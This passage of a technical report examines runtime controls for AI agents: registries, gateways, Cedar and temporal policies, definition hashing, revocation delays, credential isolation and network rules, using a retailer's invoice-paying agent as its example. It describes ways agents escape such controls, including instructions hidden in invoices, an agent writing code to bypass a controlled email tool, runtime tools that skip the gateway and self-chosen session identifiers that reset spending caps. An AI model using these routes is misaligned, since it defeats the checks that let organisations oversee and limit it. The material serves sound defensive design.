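(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ means only what the two scopes have in common, and ∪ means everything in either. Document-reader can use only the resources, actions and data that are open to both agents, and it is subject to the prohibitions on both. Even if its own role also covers employment contracts, it can't open them while it works for invoice-payer.

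The chain also has a budget, with ceilings on the depth of delegation, the number of irreversible effects, the total potential damage and several other quantities. A later agent can't raise a ceiling, and whatever earlier agents have used counts against it. Muruaga proves from these rules that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one step to the next. A hijacked document-reader could therefore reach only what invoice-payer could already reach. The part of the proof about damage depends on a score between 0 and 1 that the organisation must assign to each resource. If the organisation scores the supplier's bank details close to 0, the budget won't protect them much.

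Limiting an agent to the overlap between its scope and its caller's can block it from services it needs. Suppose invoice-payer asks a currency agent for today's exchange rate, which the currency agent gets from an outside service. Invoice-payer's record doesn't include that service, so the currency agent can't use it while working for invoice-payer. The retailer can fix this by adding the service to invoice-payer's record, but then the agent that can make payments can also connect to an outside service. With many specialist agents, the one at the top of the chain would need the permissions of all of them.

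Information also passes from a sub-agent back to the agent that called it. If document-reader opens the health insurer's invoice and returns a summary, invoice-payer now holds details of employees' treatments without having opened the file. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, suggest that a sub-agent should at least pass back the highest sensitivity level of the data it touched, so that later checks on the main agent can take it into account. They do not settle how much of a sub-agent's violation should count against the agent that called it.

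Sub-agents often exist for a single task, and nobody can fill in a form for each one. Oswal and Cadeddu expect that if people must complete a registration step first, they will either skip it or run their agents outside the controls. A registry can avoid this by holding one record for each kind of agent. SPIFFE already works this way, treating many running copies of the same software that do the same job as one workload. The retailer would register document-reader once, and the platform would issue credentials to each copy as it starts.

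### Callers that don't match a record

A caller can fail to match the registry in at least six ways, and some are much harder to detect than others.

| Case | Example at the retailer | What the gateway needs in order to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No identity | The marketing team's agent sends only a copied API key | A rule that a key alone is not enough |
| Identity without a record | A developer deploys an experimental agent, and the platform gives it a certificate | A lookup in the registry |
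| Suspended or expired record | Invoice-payer keeps running after 31 March 2027 | A check of the state and date on each request |
| Shared service account | Invoice-payer and the refund agent use the same account | A rule that each identity belongs to one record |
| Registered identity, different software | Someone runs another program under invoice-payer's account | Evidence of which program is running |
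| Registered agent that has changed | A developer edits invoice-payer's prompt | A comparison with the registered version |

An agent can have a valid identity without a registry record. Google Cloud assigns an identity whenever someone deploys an agent on a supported service, so the certificate proves that the agent was deployed but not that it was approved. A gateway that accepts any valid certificate would let in every experiment developers have deployed on the platform.

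A service account is an account for programs, and teams often share one to avoid setting up another. If invoice-payer and the refund agent share an account, the gateway can't tell whose record to apply. Allowing whatever either record permits would let invoice-payer issue refunds, while allowing only what both permit would block both agents. Oswal and Cadeddu add that using a service account for an agent destroys attribution, so nobody can tell afterwards which agent made a payment. It makes sense to treat a shared account as unregistered until each agent has its own identity. Google's agent identities, unlike its ordinary service accounts, are separate by default.

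Different software running under a registered identity is harder to catch. In the SPIRE sequence, the helper gives invoice-payer's certificate to any process that meets the conditions. If the conditions mention only an account, an intruder who can start programs under that account gets a genuine certificate. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises SPIFFE for tying an identity only to a running workload. It proposes an identity card that also covers the developer, the code package and the operator, with a separate signature for each, so that an intruder who took over the retailer's systems could not pass off a different code package as the original. *InterSAGE* is a position paper and leaves proofs and performance tests to later publications. Its argument is sound but incomplete, because a signature on a package is useful only if something compares the package with the program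 that is actually running.

### Agents that change after registration

Kaptein and colleagues propose such a comparison. When someone registers an agent, the registry stores a hash of its definition. At the start of each task, the policy engine (their term for the component that makes the gateway's decisions) hashes the running definition and compares the result with the stored hash. If the two differ, it rejects the agent before the first step. Anyone who revises the prompt or adds a tool has to register the agent again, and the new hash replaces the old one.

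Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so the comparison shows that something changed but not what. The hashes won't match whether a developer corrects a spelling mistake in invoice-payer's prompt or deletes the instruction to check each invoice against a purchase order.

If the agent supplies its own hash, a modified agent could send the old value, so the platform has to read the running definition itself. It also has to read the definition consistently, because the same settings in a different order would produce a different hash, and the gateway would refuse an unchanged agent.

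Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, which is developing a product that runs an integrity check at the start of each task, but the paper gives no figures on how many unauthorised changes the check catches or how often it stops legitimate work.

The hash is compared only at the start of each task, so the check misses changes that an agent able to run code makes to itself during the task. In one of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, an agent writes a helper function that sends email directly, bypassing the email tool that the organisation controls. Checking only at the start may be acceptable for an agent whose tasks last a few minutes, but an agent that works on one task for a week would need further checks along the way, perhaps before each payment.

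The hash also covers only what the organisation has in its possession, and much of what determines an agent's behaviour lies elsewhere:

- **The model.** Invoice-payer's definition probably contains the name of a model that another company hosts. If the provider updates the model behind that name, the agent may behave differently while its definition stays the same. Specifying a dated version helps where the provider offers one, until the provider retires it.
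- **Remote tools.** An agent that uses MCP reads each tool's description from the server that offers the tool. Oswal and Cadeddu note that editing this description changes an agent's behaviour without changing any code or package version. The retailer could hash the descriptions as they arrive and refuse a tool whose description has changed. That would not catch a server that keeps the description and changes what the tool does, as the malicious tools in Ravindran and Deochake's test did.
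- **Software dependencies.** A definition may ask for the latest version of a library, and the latest version can change overnight. Hashing the finished software package instead of the list of ingredients mostly solves this.
- **Content read during the task.** A support ticket or an invoice can contain instructions that the agent then follows. The agent's definition is unchanged, and it has still stopped doing its job.
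- **Memory.** Agents that remember earlier tasks can drift gradually from how they behaved at registration. Kaptein and colleagues suggest tracking behaviour over many tasks to detect this, but say nobody has settled how much drift should count.

Oswal and Cadeddu explain that when a gateway misses such a change, an agent with a compromised dependency still proves its identity, requests only permitted actions and leaves an accurate log. They acknowledge that their own system doesn't yet check what an agent is made of before allowing an action. They also say that one of their other verification components verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The retailer can guard against such a failure by periodically changing a test agent and confirming that the gateway rejects it.

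### Which changes should require a new registration

Registering an agent again after every edit means nobody has to judge which edits matter, which is hard with language models. A developer might delete one sentence from a prompt and call the change minor, even though the sentence was the one about purchase orders. The developer also has a reason to call it minor, since that avoids a delay. After an incident, a complete series of hashes also lets investigators establish exactly which version made a payment.

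The burden depends on how long registration takes. A team that adjusts its prompt every day can't wait two days for each approval. It might save its changes for one large monthly revision, which is harder to review, or move the prompt into a separate file that the agent loads at startup. If the hash doesn't cover that file, editing the prompt won't change the hash, and the retailer's check will still pass. Reviewers who receive thirty trivial changes a week will also soon start approving them without reading them.

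The alternative is to require a new registration only for material changes, such as a new tool, a new data class, a higher payment limit or a different model. Software can detect most of these by comparing fields in the record. It can't reliably tell whether a prompt edit is material, so this approach is weakest for prompts, where a small edit can do the most damage.

Registering a version and having a person approve it are separate steps, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Kaptein and colleagues require a new registration for every change, but software can do the registration checks they describe, such as whether the record gives a purpose and an owner, in seconds. The retailer's build system, which assembles and releases new versions of its software, could automatically register a new hash for every edit. A person would need to approve changes to tools, permissions, limits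 or the model. For a change to the prompt, the build system could run the new version on a few hundred old invoices, including some known frauds, and call in a reviewer if the agent paid any it shouldn't.

Under this arrangement, anyone who controls the build system can register whatever they like, so a second person should review each edit before it reaches that system, as many software teams already require. The tests will also miss frauds that don't resemble the old ones. Companies usually replace running copies of a program a few at a time, so if the registry retired the old hash as soon as the new one arrived, the gateway would refuse the remaining old copies at their next task. Accepting both hashes for an hour or so would prevent that, but it isn't suitable when the retailer is replacing the old version because it is dangerous.

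Nobody appears to have measured how either policy works in practice. Based on the arguments alone, it seems better to compute a new hash for every edit but require human approval for only some edits, provided the hash covers every file the agent loads.

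## How the gateway decides on a request

Once the gateway has established that a request comes from invoice-payer, it has to decide whether to forward the request to the tool. It can do this in nine steps:

1. Authenticate the caller. Refuse if it can't prove its identity.
2. Find the registry record for that identity. Refuse if there is none.
3. Check the record's lifecycle state and expiry date, and compare the running version with the registered one. Refuse if any of these is wrong.
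4. Check that the record lists the tool, the environment and the destination. Refuse if any is missing.
5. Check the arguments, such as the amount and currency of a payment.
6. Check conditions that depend on earlier steps, such as how much the agent has already paid towards this invoice.
7. If the request needs approval, hold it until the approval system confirms that a person has agreed. Refuse if no answer comes in time.
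8. Release the request to the tool. After a hold, check the record again first, because someone may have suspended the agent in the meantime.
9. Log the decision and the reason. A refusal at any earlier step goes straight here.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, a specification for gateways of this kind, require a similar fixed order. If the checks are p₁ to pₙ, the gateway reports the first one that request r fails:

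i* = min { i : pᵢ(r) = false }

The same failure therefore always produces the same reason code, which the agent's software can use to decide what to do next. It can get a new credential if the old one has expired, but it should alert a person instead of retrying if the request was refused on policy grounds. Checking identity first also prevents unidentified callers from learning which tools exist.

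Zhu and colleagues place a rate limit soon after the identity check. Their reference software accepts up to 240 requests a minute from each combination of key and network address. They also require that a refused request leave nothing behind, such as a draft payment that someone might later approve by mistake. The gateway logs every decision about a caller it has identified, but it may count failed attempts by unknown callers instead of logging each one, since an attacker could otherwise flood the log.

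The reference software passed its 20 unit tests, which cover immediate revocation and the approval of drafts. The tests check only three of the reason codes, and the researchers say they have not yet tested complete logging.

### Five requests from invoice-payer

| Request | Check that decides it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a 480-euro invoice | All checks pass | Released |
| Issue a refund to a customer | Tool | Refused |
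| Pay 450 euros towards an invoice on which the agent has already paid 450 | Earlier steps | Held for approval |
| Pay a 900-euro invoice in one payment | Approval | Held for approval |
| Read an invoice at 9:01 a.m., after someone suspended the agent at 9:00 | Lifecycle state | Refused |

The gateway refuses the refund without checking its amount, because invoice-payer's record doesn't list the refund tool. If the agent tried the same refund at 9:01, the gateway would report the suspension as the reason and never reach the tool check.

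The second 450-euro payment is under the limit, but it brings the total for the invoice to 900 euros, so a gateway that keeps a running total holds the payment.

After the suspension, the gateway refuses even requests to read an invoice, which are normally harmless. The retailer may have suspended the agent because it suspects that someone has taken control of the agent, in which case letting it read supplier bank details could do harm.

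### Writing the rules in Cedar

Cedar is AWS's open-source language for writing such rules. Since March 2026, customers of AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, have been able to attach Cedar policies to a gateway as a standard feature, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

A Cedar policy permits or forbids a principal (who is asking) to take an action on a resource, if certain conditions hold. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway translates a tool call into these terms by taking the principal from the caller's token and the action from the tool's name. The resource is the gateway itself, and the tool's arguments go into a field called the context.

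A simplified policy for invoice-payer might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-payer",
  action == Action::"make_payment",
  resource == Gateway::"production"
)
when {
  context.input.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 50000
};

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.record_state != "active" };
```

The permit policy lets invoice-payer make payments of up to 500 euros. The forbid policy blocks every action by any agent whose record isn't active. It works only if the gateway adds the record's state to the context, because the context in AWS's example contains only the tool's arguments.

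Cedar combines policies according to three rules:

- If no policy matches a request, Cedar denies it.
- If any forbid matches, Cedar denies the request, however many permits also match.
- If at least one permit matches and no forbid does, Cedar allows the request.

A 900-euro payment by invoice-payer matches neither policy, so Cedar denies it. To let approved payments through, the retailer would add another permit that requires proof of approval.

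Because a forbid always overrides a permit, the order of the policies doesn't matter. A security team can add a forbid without reading the hundreds of permits that other teams have written, and no later permit can undo it. The drawback is that granting an exception requires editing the forbid, which may belong to another team.

It is easy to make small mistakes when translating a business rule into a policy. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the rule allows refunds of 500 dollars or less, but the policy tests for amounts below 500. The policy would wrongly deny a refund of exactly 500 dollars, which is safer than allowing a refund the rule forbids.

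AWS can translate plain English into Cedar, check the result against the tool's definition, and look for policies that are too loose or too strict. These checks can confirm that a policy is valid, but someone still has to compare it with what the finance department meant. *Policy Overview* lists the lack of date comparisons as a limitation, so with the version it describes, the gateway would have to check invoice-payer's expiry date outside Cedar.

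### Finding the argument that matters

The payment policy works because its author knew that make_payment has an argument called amount_cents. Writing policies is harder for a company with hundreds of tools, because different developers use different names for the same kind of argument. The argument that limits the number of results may be called limit in one tool, maxResults in another and count in a third.

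*AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) tries to control requests that could overload a tool, such as a call for thousands of images. Before the system goes live, a language model reads each tool's definition and works out what kind of data the tool handles, whether it retrieves, changes or deletes that data, and which arguments could use excessive resources. It then maps those arguments to a common vocabulary and stores the result. An administrator can write one rule about a shared term such as `num_records`, and the gateway applies it to every tool with an argument mapped to that term, without calling the model again.

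The researchers labelled 937 tools from 56 MCP servers by hand and compared the model's answers with their labels. The model identified the kind of data correctly for about 99% of tools and the operation for 97%. It matched arguments to the right common names in 83% of cases. It recognised 86% of the 441 tools with an argument that someone could abuse, missing about 63. The system may do worse on unfamiliar tools, because the researchers based the hints in the model's instructions on the same 937 definitions.

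They also tested the gateway on an image server they had built. After 118 trial runs, they set a limit of 10 images per request, which had kept errors below 0.1%. They then simulated 200 users who each asked for 1,000 images at once. All 200 requests succeeded with AEGIS, compared with 4 without it.

The second figure is puzzling because the researchers also say the gateway rejects requests above the limit. The test may have counted a quick refusal as a success, or the gateway may have reduced the number of images. The result is good evidence that the server stayed up, but weaker evidence that users got what they asked for.

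A more serious gap is that AEGIS treats a call to an unclassified tool as out of scope and lets it pass without applying the limits, which is the reverse of default deny. AEGIS narrows this gap by automatically classifying a server's tools when someone registers the server. But it looks up stored classifications by server, tool name and parameters, so a tool whose developer has added a parameter might also pass unchecked. It would be safer to refuse calls to unclassified tools, or to hold them for the half a second or so that classification takes.

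### Sequences that a tool list can't block

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they happen, gives another example of permitted steps that do harm together. An agent reads customers' personal data from a database and then emails the data to an outside partner.

Kaptein and colleagues describe ordinary access control with a formula that shows why it misses such sequences:

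π_access(A, P, s*, Σ) = 0 if τ* ∈ Allowed(A), and 1 otherwise

A is the agent, and P is its path, the steps it has completed so far in the task. The proposed action is s*, which has a type τ* (such as "send email") and an input (such as the recipient and text). Σ is information the gateway keeps about all the organisation's agents. A result of 0 means the action is acceptable, and 1 means it violates the policy.

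The result depends only on A and τ*. Suppose the retailer wants its agent to email anyone until it reads customer data, and then to stop emailing outsiders. The function would have to return 0 before the agent reads the data and 1 afterwards. But the agent and the type of action are the same both times, so the result must be the same, and a tool list can only allow both emails or block both.

Kaptein and colleagues' general policy function can use all four inputs, and its result can be anything from 0 to 1:

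πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The letter j identifies the policy, and the result is meant to be the probability that the action would violate that policy. Errico's policy for the email example fits this form. It blocks an email if the recipient is outside the company and the agent accessed personal data earlier in the session.

For most policies, the gateway can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole path each time. These might include the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved the task and how many steps the agent has taken.

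Errico's policy depends on what the agent has read rather than on detecting customer data in the email. That is sensible, because a language model can summarise or reword data until no filter recognises it. But the policy also blocks harmless messages. For example, an agent that looks up one customer's address in the morning can't send a supplier an order in the afternoon unless it starts a new session. AARM also requires a gateway to treat data it can't classify as having the highest sensitivity, so a company that has labelled little of its data would see many such refusals.

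Errico also suggests measuring how far an agent has strayed from its task. Software would convert the user's original request and the proposed action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculate how much the lists differ. This might catch an agent that starts by preparing for a meeting and ends up opening confidential strategy papers. It would do little against the fake 480-euro invoice, since paying an invoice is what someone asked invoice-payer to do.

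The shared information, Σ, matters when the problem isn't visible in any single agent's path. Suppose two copies of invoice-payer each pay 450 euros towards the same 900-euro invoice. Each copy's path contains one permitted payment, so the gateway has to compare the two paths. Kaptein and colleagues use Kyvvu's product as their illustration. It updates its shared information with a slight delay, and they acknowledge that it could miss violations when many agents act at once.

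### Combining several policies into one score

Several policies may apply to one action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into a single score:

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

The product (∏) multiplies the chances that the action complies with each policy. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the action violates at least one. If three policies return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then

v = 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.496

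The organisation sets thresholds that determine whether the gateway lets the action pass, pauses it or blocks it. Kaptein and colleagues propose setting these thresholds to keep expected violations across all agents within a fixed limit.

If any policy returns 1, the product is zero and v is 1. Kaptein and colleagues point out that most practical policies return only 0 or 1. For these, the formula has the same effect as a Cedar forbid, and it differs only when policies return values in between.

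The gateway might block an action even though no single policy found much wrong with it, because many minor concerns can add up to a refusal. For example, ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this problem and note that the tools to detect it don't exist yet.

The other problem is that the multiplication is valid only if the policies' violations are independent, which is an unstated assumption. Suppose two policies each return 0.5 because the agent has read sensitive data. If the action would violate either both policies or neither, the true chance of a violation is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.75. For the ten minor concerns, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50, depending on how much the violations overlap.

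The inputs aren't real probabilities yet either. One of the proposed policies divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the maximum level. An agent that has read level 3 data on a scale up to 5 gets 0.6 when it tries to send anything outside, but nobody has shown that 60% of such messages are violations. Kyvvu therefore treats its scores as measures of seriousness. Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, so they can't show whether combined scores catch more violations than yes-or-no rules. Until someone tests this, the general policy function looks more useful than the score.

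### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon's temporal policies let the AgentCore gateway use earlier events in a session, as well as the current request, to make its decision. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lists several uses, including enforcing the order of steps, capping total spending and requiring a person's approval for valuable transactions.

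Customers write these policies in a language called Dogwood. According to AWS, the policies can test whether an event happened earlier within a set period or whether a condition has held since some event, and they can count events or add up their values. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account the agent has already looked up, which would stop the agent from paying an account number it had made up.

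A spending cap is harder to write than it looks because agents often make several calls at the same time. InfoQ (2026) recounts an example from AWS in which the cap is 5,000 dollars and an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars before any of them has finished. If the policy adds up responses from the payment system, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three transfers go through. If the policy adds up requests instead, a change of one word, the gateway refuses the third transfer.

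If the gateway adds up requests to enforce a spending cap, a payment that fails at the bank might still count towards the cap and block a legitimate second attempt. The gateway can avoid this by reserving the amount when the request arrives and releasing it if the payment fails.

The history covers a single session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller creates the session's identifier and sends it with each request. If a temporal policy applies and the identifier is missing, the request fails. An agent that could choose its own identifier could spend 5,000 dollars, start a new session with an empty history and spend another 5,000. The retailer should therefore have trusted software outside the agent assign the identifier, and use the payment system to enforce any limit that must hold across sessions.

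One of Cedar's main advantages is that AWS has tools that can analyse a set of policies mathematically, for example to find one that permits too much. InfoQ reports that these tools don't work on temporal conditions, so a company might use ordinary Cedar for most of its rules and temporal policies only for the few that depend on past events.

### Answers other than yes or no

AARM requires a system to support five decisions: allow an action, deny it, modify it, ask a person to approve it (which Errico calls "step-up"), or defer it until more information is available.

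Modifying a request works well when an agent is asking for data. If it asks for 1,000 records and the limit is 10, the gateway can change the number and return 10. Modifying works badly for payments, because if the gateway cut a 900-euro payment to 500 euros, the supplier would receive only part of the money and the agent might record the invoice as paid.

When invoice-payer tries to make a 900-euro payment, the gateway holds it for step-up approval. Zhu and colleagues go further and require approval by default for any action that changes data. Their gateway saves the action as a draft for a person to review, unless an administrator has allowed automatic execution for a limited period.

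For high-risk actions, a gateway can also tie approval to the exact request. It calculates a hash of the tool's name, the arguments and a summary of the expected effects. If the agent later submits a different amount or payee, the hash won't match and the gateway won't execute the request. An optional check detects changes in the outside world, so the gateway also refuses if someone edits the supplier's bank details between the approval and the payment. Zhu and colleagues had not yet tested this check in the version they evaluated.

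Agents often retry a request when they get no answer, which could pay a supplier twice. Each intended payment therefore carries its own key. If a second request has the same key, the gateway returns the earlier result without paying again.

The gateway defers a request when it lacks information that a person might not have either. Suppose invoice-payer has sent 450 euros towards an invoice, the bank hasn't confirmed the payment, and the agent tries to send another 450 euros. The gateway can't calculate the total yet, so it waits for the bank. AARM also requires deferral when two policies of equal priority conflict. This can't happen in Cedar, because a forbid policy overrides a permit policy.

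Under Errico's rule, actions that depend on the result of a deferred action must also wait, while unrelated ones should continue. If too many actions are waiting, the gateway refuses new ones. If a deferred action times out, the gateway refuses it by default, so an attacker can't get a payment through just by making the gateway wait.

### Hiding tools the agent may not use

When an agent asks through MCP which tools are available, the gateway can list only those the agent may use. In Zhu and colleagues' notation, the list for an agent a is

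VisibleTools(a) = { t ∈ T : ReqScopes(t) ⊆ Scopes(a) and PolicyAllows(a, t) }

The gateway shows an agent a tool only if the agent has every permission the tool requires and no further policy rules it out. The invoice-payer agent would see read_invoice and make_payment, but not the refund tool.

Hiding tools that the agent can't use keeps it from making plans that depend on them, and gives an attacker who controls the agent less information. The gateway still has to check each call, because the agent could have an old copy of the tool list, or an instruction hidden in an invoice could name the refund tool. If the gateway hid the tool but still forwarded calls to it, anyone who knew its name could use it.

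### How many calls follow a suspension

Reading a record from the registry takes time, so a gateway may keep a copy and reuse it. If someone suspends the agent, the copy is out of date until the gateway refreshes it. The number of calls that can still get through is the agent's call rate multiplied by that delay.

Suppose invoice-payer makes 120 calls a minute, the gateway keeps a copy of each record for 60 seconds, and credentials last 5 minutes. The averages below assume the suspension comes at a random moment and the agent renews its credential only when the old one expires.

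| Design | Longest delay | Most calls after suspension | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway reads the current record on every request | None | 0 | 0 |
| The gateway reuses a copy of the record for 60 seconds | 1 minute | 120 | 60 |
| The gateway checks only the credential, and the issuer stops renewing it at once | 5 minutes | 600 | 300 |
| The gateway checks only the credential, and the issuer reuses a copy of the record for 60 seconds | 6 minutes | 720 | 360 |

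The last design is worse because the delays add up. The issuer can renew the credential just before its copy of the record expires, and the new credential then works for another 5 minutes. If the gateway also checks a copy of the record, the maximum stays at 120 calls, because the gateway refuses the agent when that copy expires.

If each call were a 500-euro payment, 120 calls would cost the retailer 60,000 euros and 720 would cost 360,000. A gateway that relied only on a 24-hour certificate, such as the ones Google issues, could let through 172,800 calls.

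Even with no copies of the record, the retailer can't recall a payment that the gateway released a moment before the suspension. The gateway can still stop a payment that is waiting for approval if it checks the record again before release.

Zhu and colleagues require revocation to take effect immediately on every route through the gateway, including the list of tools. They recommend credentials that mean nothing by themselves, so the gateway has to look each one up on its own server and detects any revocation immediately. This requires a lookup for every request, and the gateway can't decide on requests when the lookup fails.

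A compromise is to reuse copies for harmless calls and read the current record before each payment. The registry could also notify the gateway of a suspension, but a notification can get lost, so the copies still need to expire. A lower rate limit also reduces the possible loss. If the gateway accepted only 10 payments a minute from invoice-payer and kept each copy for 60 seconds, it could let through 10 payments after a suspension, worth at most 5,000 euros.

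### The delay that checking adds

There is little evidence on how much a gateway slows an agent down. Errico estimates that checking a fixed rule takes less than a millisecond, while measuring how far an action has strayed from the original request could add tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Kaptein and colleagues expect the delay to be modest compared with the time the language model takes, but give no figures. Zhu and colleagues give no figures either.

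In Priya and colleagues' overload test, the median response time was 15.4 seconds without AEGIS and 2.4 seconds with it. The difference reflects the image server's recovery from overload, so we can't use it to calculate how long the gateway's check took.

At 120 calls a minute, invoice-payer makes one call every half second. If it waits for each call to finish before making the next, a 1-millisecond check would make no noticeable difference, but a 200-millisecond check would reduce its rate to about 86 calls a minute. Rules that depend on history could slow an agent more the longer it works in one session. InfoQ reports that the time needed to evaluate Amazon's temporal policies can depend on the length of the event log.

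## Closing the other routes to production

A gateway controls only the requests that reach it, so the retailer's gateway can't stop the marketing team's agent from using its copied key.

A registered agent can also bypass the gateway by accident. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway with two agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's model and tools. When a runtime's built-in tools for commands, files and web access stayed on, the model used them to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

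*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) sets out the classical approach of restricting what an agent can reach, so that a guarantee doesn't depend on which agent is running. Predicting how each agent will behave would be a weak basis for a guarantee. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) exclude bypass from their system's guarantees because "No layer can intervene on what it never sees."

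Designers can easily overestimate how much a checkpoint covers. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a checkpoint into an operating system, claimed to cover all 123 paths between agents and the system. The author withdrew the claim after software listed the reachable paths and found 59, of which 43 went through a check.

### Making production accept only the gateway

The retailer can give the gateway a credential that no other program has, set the payment system to accept agents' requests only with that credential, and cancel the old key. The marketing team's copy of the old key then stops working. This protects the payment system wherever the caller runs, including on a laptop or a software vendor's servers.

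The web shop and the finance staff also need credentials for the payment system, so an agent that has an employee's password can still get in. Bhadane and colleagues want organisations to list every way of changing a record, including administrators' consoles and older programs. Each one must either go through the control or appear on the list as uncovered. Administrators keep emergency access, but the organisation logs it.

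The payment system should also keep its own permission checks. Muruaga says a gateway adds to these checks and doesn't replace them. If the payment system accepted any request with the gateway's credential, one badly written policy could expose every account. The payment system also needs to receive the agent's identity with each request, or every agent's payments will be logged under the gateway's name.

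### Keeping keys away from agents

By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a verdict and the agent's runtime makes the call itself, so this is enough only if the runtime follows the verdict. In a stricter setting, the agent writes a placeholder where the key should go. If the gateway allows the call, it inserts the real key and forwards the call. A tool that bypasses the gateway therefore has no key to use. Kodathala considers this stronger than restricting the network, and much stronger than scanning configuration files for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.

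Agents are poor places to store keys. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are third-party add-ons that give agents new abilities. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found, because agent frameworks pass a program's printed output to the language model. A line of code that a developer added to check a connection can therefore expose a key to the model. Attackers could have used 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately.

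*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, describes an audit that found keys in start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The remedy was a small proxy beside each agent that holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests. The proxy also limits the requests' destinations, rate and size.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a commercial vault that works on the same principle. The agent's code named a service and completed a call to it without holding a reusable key, and the vault supplied no key to unrelated addresses. This shows that the method can work, but the researchers tested only one configuration, in their own account, with read-only requests.

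Keys can also be kept on the tool servers behind the gateway, as Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*. An intruder who takes over one tool server then gets only that server's keys, whereas an intruder in a central gateway could get all of them. However, the organisation has more places to secure and more keys to replace on schedule.

Okta, which sells identity software, offers the central version as a research release. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* says the product holds credentials "so the agent cannot touch them". The product covers only agents that a company's teams connect to its address, so an agent that nobody connects keeps whatever keys it already has.

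Even when agents hold no keys, someone who hijacks invoice-payer can still ask the gateway for anything the agent's record allows. Removing keys also doesn't protect a database that accepts connections from any machine on the company network without a key. And an agent that has already read customer data can send it to an outside address without a company key.

### Blocking other network traffic

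A network rule can stop agents from connecting directly to either the trusting database or the outside address. Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, blocks all traffic to and from the agents by default. It then lets them connect out only to the service that looks up network names, the gateway and the language model. The agents have no route to the Kubernetes API server, which controls the cluster of machines. When an agent needs to change something in the cluster, a tool server behind the gateway makes the change.

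Under such a rule, invoice-payer couldn't reach an unapproved currency tool, or connect directly to the bank even with a valid key. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) recommends enforcing the rule in the operating system, because a program can't opt out of it there.

The rule has to identify external services by name because their IP addresses change. Podala Narasimha reports that Google's and Microsoft's managed versions of Kubernetes support such rules, but Amazon's built-in network policy does not, so Amazon's customers need additional software or a proxy.

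Blocking the network leaves several gaps:

- **The model's address.** The agent must be able to reach its language model, so anything in its prompt can go to the model's provider.
- **Local resources.** *Stop Means Stop* notes that network controls don't cover files or memory that programs on the same machine share. The organisation has to restrict those separately.
- **Agents elsewhere.** A rule on the retailer's production network has no effect on an agent that the marketing team runs on an outside automation service. Only the payment system can turn that agent away.

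### Refusing to start unapproved agents

Kubernetes can check a program before starting it, a step called admission. Podala Narasimha uses admission to allow only tool servers that come from the company's internal store and have a valid signature. The retailer could apply the same rule to agents, and have its build system sign an agent's software package only if the registry holds an approved record for that agent. A developer's experimental agent would then not start in production, so it would never receive an identity or make a request.

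Like a definition hash, the signature doesn't detect changes to a prompt outside what it covers. Software the retailer approved for another purpose may also be able to run an agent. The retailer's platform doesn't start agents that run on laptops or a vendor's servers, so the check doesn't apply to them, and finding them is a separate task.

### Four places for the checkpoint

Errico's AARM specification compares four placements, including a network gateway. Its ratings are judgments based on how each design works, not test results.

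| Placement | What it covers | Resistance to bypass | Knowledge of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Tools that agents reach through MCP or a similar protocol, but not direct web calls, database connections, local files or commands | High | Limited to requests and responses, unless someone also passes on the user's original instruction |
| Code library inside the agent | Any tool the agent calls through the library, but not tools that developers connect without it | Medium | Full, including the conversation and the agent's memory |
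| Operating-system monitor | All network, file and program activity by the agents it monitors | Very high | None |
| Vendor integration | Agents on a vendor's servers, if the vendor offers a connection for outside policies | Depends on the vendor | Depends on the vendor |

The gateway's high rating assumes that the network sends all tool traffic through it. Without the measures above, the rating would be much lower.

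A code library can compare a request with everything the user has asked for, so it is the best place to detect an agent that has strayed from its task. But it relies on developers to connect every tool. *Stop Means Stop* points out that if they forget one, that tool runs unchecked and nothing signals the omission.

The operating-system monitor has the opposite strengths. It can block a connection to a forbidden address however the agent makes it, but it can't distinguish a payment of 480 euros from one of 4,800, especially if the connection is encrypted. Errico therefore doesn't allow vendors to claim AARM compliance based on this monitor alone, and recommends it as a backstop.

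Vendor integration is for products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, where the customer controls neither the code nor the network. The vendor has to get a decision from the customer's policy service before each action. The customer has to trust that the vendor does this every time. If the vendor doesn't offer this integration, the customer can still put checks in front of its own tools, but these protect only those tools.

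For invoice-payer, the best combination seems to be a gateway and an operating-system rule that blocks connections to other destinations. The gateway can read the amounts and payees that the payment rules depend on. A code library would be worth the extra work only if the rules depended on the conversation that led to the payment.

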